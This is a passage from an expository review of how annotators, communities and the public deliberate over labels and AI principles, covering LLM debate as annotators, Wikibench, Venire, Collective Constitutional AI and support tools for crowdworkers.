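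Another test is to have annotators label new examples alone. If they have learned a rule, they should apply it correctly, which Ho and Yin's workers didn't do without expert explanations. The site should also have some annotators review their labels without any discussion. Otherwise, the conversation may get credit for corrections that people would have made by themselves.

A newcomer can reveal how much of a group's understanding is missing from its written guidelines. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators all agreed on whether a text expressed stigma for 62% of items. When a new person joined two of them for the next round, agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. These numbers don't show who was right, since the experienced pair might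 have understood the concept better or might have settled into an overly narrow reading that only an outsider would question. In response, the team held more discussions and revised the guidelines.

As a further check, two separate groups could discuss the same comments. If both conclude that the joke about the mayor is harmless, they probably found a reason that people generally accept. If each group is unanimous but they reach opposite conclusions, the result depended on who was in each group.

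Some disagreements have no right answer. Schaekermann et al. (2018) criticise earlier work on deliberation for assuming that every disagreement can be resolved. Two readers may understand a joke the same way and still differ on whether it belongs under a news article. The site should then keep both labels and the reasons for them instead of pressing the readers to agree.

### Discussion between language models

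Language models can also exchange reasons, and much more cheaply than people. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,000 examples from finance, law and biomedicine that human experts had already labelled. Three different models each gave a label and a reason. If they disagreed, each received all the labels and reasons and answered again, for up to two rounds. A majority vote settled any remaining disagreements.

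Accuracy rose with each round of discussion, and discussion was more accurate than a majority vote on the models' first answers. Agreement rose much more and was almost perfect by the end. But the models still got some examples wrong even though at least one of them had started with the right label. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its answer, whether or not it was right. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs more readily, but not reliably to the correct label.

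These models are well behind the best available in late 2026, so newer ones may respond to arguments more sensibly. Even then, copies of one model still won't bring different knowledge to the discussion. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), two instances of GPT-4o imitated two human experts who had labelled the same conversations and then agreed on final labels. Working separately, the instances matched the experts' final labels 40.2% and 41.3% of the time. After debating each other, they matched 41.3% of the time.

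The researchers also gave each instance the label its expert had originally chosen, then had the two debate for up to ten rounds. The instances reached the experts' final label only about half the time. Where the experts had started with different labels and settled on one of them, picking one of the two at random would do about as well. The choice of model affected the labels more than telling the model to act like a particular expert did. A site that wants two opinions from machines should therefore use two different models, and check that their mistakes differ, before paying for them to debate.

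## What changes when a community becomes part of the loop?

A standing community can keep the answers its annotators work out and pass them on. When two annotators settle a question in a chat, the next pair with the same problem usually has to start again. A community may also include someone who can take a question to the requester. You et al. proposed making such a group a permanent part of the loop, a design they call extended human-in-the-loop (eHITL). eHITL treats the community mainly as a source of help for the individual labeller, while Rahwan's society-in-the-loop treats people as members of a society with conflicting interests.

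### A reporter in a firefighter's uniform

The proposal came out of a South Korean government project that ran from August to October 2020. Labellers watched clips from news and entertainment programmes, drew boxes around objects and actions, and gave each box one of 1,763 labels. Every clip needed at least six labels. Social enterprises hired and trained the labellers, many of whom were older people, women returning to work after a career break, or North Korean defectors. You and colleagues analysed the labels of 75 people from five of these enterprises and interviewed 32 people. They also read three months of one enterprise's group chat, which had 13 members and about 1,100 lines.

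The categories caused a lot of trouble. They included several species of tree but only one kind of ship, the ferry. A woman from North Korea couldn't find "basket" and assumed she didn't know the South Korean word for it, but the category didn't exist. An annotator working alone could go on making that mistake for weeks when a colleague could have corrected it in one message.

A labeller asked in the chat whether a reporter wearing a firefighter's uniform should be labelled a reporter or a firefighter. A 55-year-old colleague thought it didn't matter if people answered differently, because the model would have many other examples and clues to learn from. A manager collected opinions, asked the project manager, and then told the labellers to choose "firefighter" if the person isn't holding a microphone.

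The colleague's answer would have been reasonable if the labels varied at random, but a labeller with a private rule would have made the same choice every time. The manager's answer gave everyone in the chat the same rule. Enterprise leaders also passed questions like this to the other groups, and the project manager updated the guidelines. But a community can spread mistakes as efficiently as corrections, and everyone who followed the rule would now label a reporter with a small microphone clipped to the uniform as a firefighter.

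### What each link does

| Link | What passes along it | What happened in the Korean project |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller to machine | Labels | Labellers marked objects and actions in clips |
| Machine to labeller | Signs of improvement | Labellers noticed that the labelling tool was working better |
| Labeller to community | Questions and tips | People asked about unclear cases and shared ways to find categories |
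| Community to labeller | Answers, training and encouragement | Managers explained rules and sent corrections almost every day |
| Community to machine | Checks and requests for changes | Managers checked all the labels, and leaders suggested improvements to the tool |

This loop doesn't include the requester, but the reporter question was settled only when the manager asked the project manager. Without that contact, a community could have agreed on a rule but couldn't have known whether the project wanted it.

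The evidence is weakest for the link from machine to labeller. When the boxes began to follow moving objects more smoothly, several labellers thought the tool had learned from their work. But the improvement came from a software update unrelated to their labels. The study therefore never observed people's labels changing a model and the changed model responding to those people.

You and colleagues still see the misunderstanding as useful, because it made people proud of their work and more willing to continue. They recommend continually showing workers mechanical improvements. A requester who did this while letting workers believe their labels caused the improvements would be misleading them. It would be more honest to retrain the model and show workers some clips that it used to get wrong.

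The community's advice wasn't always about accuracy either. One manager pointed out that an action label such as "standing" could help annotators reach the required six labels. The label may be correct, but if everyone uses it this way, the dataset will have many "standing" labels and fewer for whatever else was in the pictures.

### What the labels show about bias

You et al. expect a community to reduce personal bias in the labels and, through them, bias in the model. Their study couldn't test this because it had no comparison group working without a community, and nobody trained a model on the labels and checked it for bias.

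The evidence that different groups label differently is also weaker than it first appears. You et al. compared how many times each group used certain labels, but the groups' totals ranged from 105,559 labels by older men (55 or over) to 330,790 by young women. Dividing each count by the group's total gives the following rates.

| Uses per 10,000 labels | Older women | Older men | Young women | Young men |
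|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 38.4 | 46.5 | 55.2 | 37.8 |
| Skillet | 14.2 | 12.9 | 11.7 | 12.6 |
| Dish | 96.3 | 60.7 | 86.2 | 45.1 |
| Cook (the job) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 11.9 | 28.7 |
| Plum blossom | 8.5 | 11.2 | 0 | 0 |

You et al.'s conclusion that women chose more kitchenware labels holds for "dish" but not for kitchenware in general. Young women marked "cup" 1,826 times and older men 491 times, but these counts are 0.55% and 0.47% of each group's labels. For "skillet", the difference between the two groups reverses.

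The age gap for "plum blossom" remains. Older labellers used it 253 times. Younger labellers never used it, though at the older groups' rate they would have used it about 510 times.

Age may still not explain the gap. Most of the older labellers probably worked for one enterprise that hired elderly people, so a tip passed around there could have produced it. A few clips full of blossom could also have gone mainly to older labellers, although the project assigned clips at random. The younger groups' figures also depend heavily on five people who each completed more than 20,000 tasks, while the median for all 75 labellers was 6,573.

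### Can a community agree and stay diverse?

You et al. want a wider range of people to take part so that the data becomes more diverse, but they also want the community to restrain individual judgement. These aims can conflict. An older labeller might add detail to the dataset by teaching the others to recognise plum blossom, but that detail would be lost if the group agreed to call every blossom a "tree".

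The conflict is sharper when people see the same thing and classify it differently. The project's South Korean categories treated a soldier's beret as military goods, but You and colleagues note that someone from North Korea might simply call it a hat. Once everyone follows the South Korean rule, the labels no longer show that anyone saw it differently, so even a diverse workforce can produce uniform data.

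A project can store each person's first label alongside the one the community agrees on. Engineers can then train a filter on the agreed labels and still check whether one group's first labels regularly differed from them.

### Editors who define their own test

Wikipedia uses models to find edits that damage its articles. Its editors used to label data for these models through a separate website, which gave each edit to one person and had no place for discussion. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) moved this labeling into Wikipedia. While reviewing an edit, an editor can label whether it is damaging and whether its author acted in good faith, and say how confident they are.

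Each edit has individual labels, which only the people who gave them can change, and a primary label meant to express the community's view. The first person's label becomes the primary label, and anyone can then change the primary label or open a discussion. The software doesn't set the primary label by majority vote, because under Wikipedia's rules polling is no substitute for discussion.

In a one-week study, 12 editors labelled 757 edits. Early on, they disagreed about an edit that added more links to a passage already full of them. Some thought it damaged the article by making it harder to read, while others thought it was merely unhelpful. The discussion soon turned to what "damaging" meant. Unlike the Korean labellers, who could only ask for a rule, these editors could write one. They changed the definition so that an edit that makes an article neither better nor worse now counts as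 not damaging.

They also decided what belonged in the dataset. They removed edits that only administrators could see, so that the whole community could inspect the data, and added a warning that the dataset wasn't a representative sample of Wikipedia edits. The warning was needed because the editors had labelled 61% of the edits as damaging.

Discussion sometimes supplied knowledge that one person lacked. One editor saw nothing wrong with a photograph added to an article about a Southeast Asian coffee until an editor in Singapore left a note about a copyright problem. The first editor then noticed the company logo and agreed.

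To test the labels, Kuo and colleagues had the group label 90 edits that already had labels from the old website. The two sets differed on 33. Five other editors, who hadn't seen either set, then discussed those 33, and their conclusions tended to match the Wikibench labels. This is fairly good evidence that the new labels reflect the views of more people than the 12 who made them. These five were also Wikipedia editors who had volunteered for the research, so they may share the first group's blind spots. That matters less here than it would in labeling a knee X-ray, because the question is what the editors themselves regard as damage.

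Wikibench's data also changed which of two models looked better. ORES, the older one, had learned from editors' labels. Revert-Risk, its intended replacement, had learned from which edits people later undid, and its developers had found it better at predicting those reversals in almost all cases. On Wikibench's labels, ORES scored 0.84 and Revert-Risk 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one case, Revert-Risk flagged an anti-vandalism edit because the vandal had kept undoing it. ORES had an advantage in this test because it had learned from similar labels, but editors' labels are also closer to what Wikipedia wants to detect.

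### Panels for contested cases

On Reddit, a team of volunteers usually moderates each community, but one moderator decides each case, and earlier audits found that moderators disagreed on as many as 23% of comments. Because volunteers can't discuss every comment on a busy forum, *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that sends only some cases to a panel. A model learns from past decisions how each moderator tends to rule. If it predicts disagreement, it recommends a panel, whose members vote without seeing the votes already cast. Jury learning also predicts individual votes, but it uses the predictions as the verdict, whereas Venire uses them to decide when to ask real people.

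Koshy and colleagues first simulated this on the comments that Gordon and colleagues had used for jury learning. The best method called a panel when the first person's decision conflicted with the majority the model predicted. Sending just over 30% of comments to panels gave almost the same consistency as sending all of them. (A decision counted as consistent if it matched the majority of the five people who had rated the comment, so the measure doesn't show whether the majority was right.)

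In a second, more realistic test, crowdworkers applied an actual Reddit community's rule against rudeness, and the model learned from 3,280 comments with only one label each. This time, about 60% of comments had to go to panels, so a team would need at least 600 extra decisions for every 1,000 reported comments, plus any tie-breaks.

Using panels for the comments where the model predicted the closest split did little to improve consistency. When opinion is almost evenly divided, one panel of three could easily give a different answer from the next. Such a panel may still be useful if it shows the team that a rule needs rewriting.

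Six moderators then tried the tool for about 20 minutes each, on real comments, while pretending to be new to the community. All six started panels when they were unsure, and five considered starting one when the model's prediction differed from their decision. Four also took a matching prediction as a reason not to start a panel. This saves work, but if the whole team misreads a dialect word, the model will have learned the same misreading, and its prediction will give the new moderator no reason to start a panel.

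In earlier interviews, five of eight moderators worried about the extra work, and three worried about delay. One said that if an answer took three days, the post would no longer matter. The same moderator proposed a panel from a "sister community", which might catch a mistake the whole team shares. Another suggested using panels for appeals, so a single moderator could still act at once. The research didn't test Venire on live cases in any Reddit community, so it can't show whether busy volunteers would keep voting.

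### Principles written by the public

Wikibench lets a community shape how a model is tested. A community can also influence training by writing the principles an AI judge uses to compare a language model's answers. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Collective Constitutional AI* with 1,002 adults chosen to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. Participants submitted 1,127 statements proposing rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals.

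The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275. Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. Suppose one group contains 65% of the participants. If 95% of that group and 40% of the other support a statement, about 76% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The lowest score that qualified was about 0.72, so only the second statement would qualify.

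The researchers merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions, and trained a model on them. They trained another model in the same way on principles published by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The two sets of principles shared roughly half their ideas. The public's principles put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a test for social bias, including disability, age and race. It did about as well as the other model in language and mathematics, and people who talked to both found them similarly helpful. But the researchers had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) also notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows a specific principle. The lower bias is encouraging, but a model could score better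 on that test and still ignore much of what the public asked for.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring method reduces the problem by giving the smaller group something close to a veto, but this excludes the statements on which the groups disagreed. The constitution then doesn't mention those disputes, and the model has to settle them in some other way.

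*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) later used the public's 75 clauses to evaluate other models, with 40 questions for each clause and a language model as the judge. Reusing the clauses takes less work than holding a new vote, but it applies the views of one group of Americans to models they were never asked about.

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to sensitive prompts. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. That model had also trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may not have come from the rules. OpenAI made the final decision on the changes suggested by the disagreements, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. It didn't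 ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose keeping disputes in the text of a model's constitution. It would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would have a main version and one or more minority versions, with a record of who supported each and why. Later reviewers could then adopt a minority version, or notice that the same group kept losing. The model would still need instructions for contested cases, such as presenting several views, following the main version by default, or passing the case to a person.

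### Support for the workers themselves

These designs mostly help people do a task better for the requester who set it. Workers may also want help that serves their own interests, such as learning to work faster or finding out which requesters treat people badly.

In *Crowd Coach*, Chiang, Kasunic and Savage (2018) built a browser tool that let Mechanical Turk workers give one another tips of up to 100 characters. Workers voted on the tips, and the best appeared beside the task. To test the tool, the researchers recruited 90 beginners to transcribe three short audio recordings. A third saw no tips, a third saw random tips, and a third saw tips that other workers had rated highly.

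People who saw the highly rated tips took about 30% less time than those who saw none, with no significant difference in accuracy. At a fixed price per recording, that would raise hourly earnings by about 43%. Random tips didn't make people faster, so the selection mattered. The experiment can't show whether tips would help with a task like labelling toxicity, where a popular tip might spread one person's interpretation to everyone.

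In a separate trial that lasted about two weeks, 179 workers installed the tool and 96 of them wrote 363 tips. Some said they wanted to help people who were struggling as they once had. But Chiang and colleagues point out that workers who explain how to do a well-paid requester's tasks may face more competition for them. The researchers paid workers to install the tool, so the trial doesn't show how many would have joined or continued without payment.

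Turkopticon, another browser tool, let workers rate requesters. Requesters could already see official ratings of workers, and the tool gave workers some similar information about requesters. Workers can also share this kind of information on forums, and most of the Mechanical Turk workers whom Yin and colleagues mapped used at least one. A warning there can help the next worker avoid a bad requester, but it doesn't recover pay for work the requester has already rejected.

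Workers can describe problems in a group chat, but they need an organisation that can negotiate, such as the Communications Workers of America union, to take those problems up. The Korean enterprises played this role to a limited extent. Their leaders met the project's organisers once or twice a month and raised problems with working hours and the tool. But the enterprises had also hired the labellers. People used the chat to complain about software errors and tiredness, and might have been less willing to complain there about a manager.

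Who is listening matters even more when people need to talk about disturbing material. Some moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey doubted that their company's wellbeing services were confidential, and moderators may also not want to burden their families. A group of colleagues could avoid both problems if managers stayed out of it. Its members would already know what the work is like, so nobody would have to describe a video in detail to explain its effect. But someone who looks at abuse all day may not want to hear about it in the evening, so the group should be voluntary and meet in paid time. It also shouldn't be a substitute for professional care or for showing each person less harmful material.

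### Who pays, who is missing and who decides

Discussion takes time, and how annotators are paid determines who bears the cost. Suppose the news site pays ten cents a label and each label takes 20 seconds. If 13 annotators spend five minutes discussing a sarcastic comment, they lose 65 minutes of work, or $19.50 in pay. The discussion may be worth that much to the site if it settles hundreds of later comments, but the annotators pay for it. An hourly wage would move the cost to the site.

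Kuo and colleagues offered the 12 Wikipedia editors in their study $150 each, and some declined because they saw the research as part of their voluntary work for Wikipedia. They were improving tools that their own community uses. A company that relied on the same goodwill to improve a product it sells would get free labels from people who might otherwise expect to be paid.

Communities can also leave out the people they are meant to include. A sixth enterprise in the Korean project employed people with developmental disabilities, who found it difficult to choose six labels for a clip. Their managers gave them simpler jobs, such as marking every head or car. The workers shared accounts, so You and colleagues couldn't tell who had made which label and excluded the whole group from the analysis. The pandemic also prevented interviews. The study therefore provides the least evidence about whether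 the design works for the people who needed the most support. In the American experiment, Huang and colleagues screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. OpenAI's participants had to be able to read English.

Confidentiality limits both the communities and the research on them. A client that won't tell annotators its name is unlikely to let them discuss its data with outsiders. In Korea, the other enterprises cited privacy and refused to let researchers read their chats. The account of how a community helps therefore comes from the one group that agreed, and a group with more conflict might have been less willing to share its chats.

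Within a community, active or senior members can gain more influence than the rules give them. Because Wikibench shows who gave each label, one Wikipedia editor worried that "small guys" would follow the "big guys". Venire reduces this pressure by hiding votes, but people with more free time can still take part in more panels. They may also have the most time to argue over a primary label.

Beltoft and colleagues simulated deliberate capture, in which some of 1,000 citizens try to insert harmful provisions into a constitution. A 50-member committee, half developers and half citizens chosen by lot, votes on the proposals. The process held up reliably until more than 55% of the citizens were trying to capture it, but that result assumes every developer is honest. In a version that also included people who flooded the committee with false disputes, the result depended almost entirely on the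 developers' share of the seats when at least three-quarters of the citizens were hostile. Developers with three-quarters of the seats kept out nearly all harmful provisions, but with a quarter or fewer they typically couldn't stop such provisions from taking over the document.

That protection gives the developers a permanent majority, and the simulation didn't test what happens when the developers try to capture the process. Even when everyone was honest, an average of 465 items were still waiting for review at the end, because citizens submitted proposals and disputes faster than the committee could consider them.
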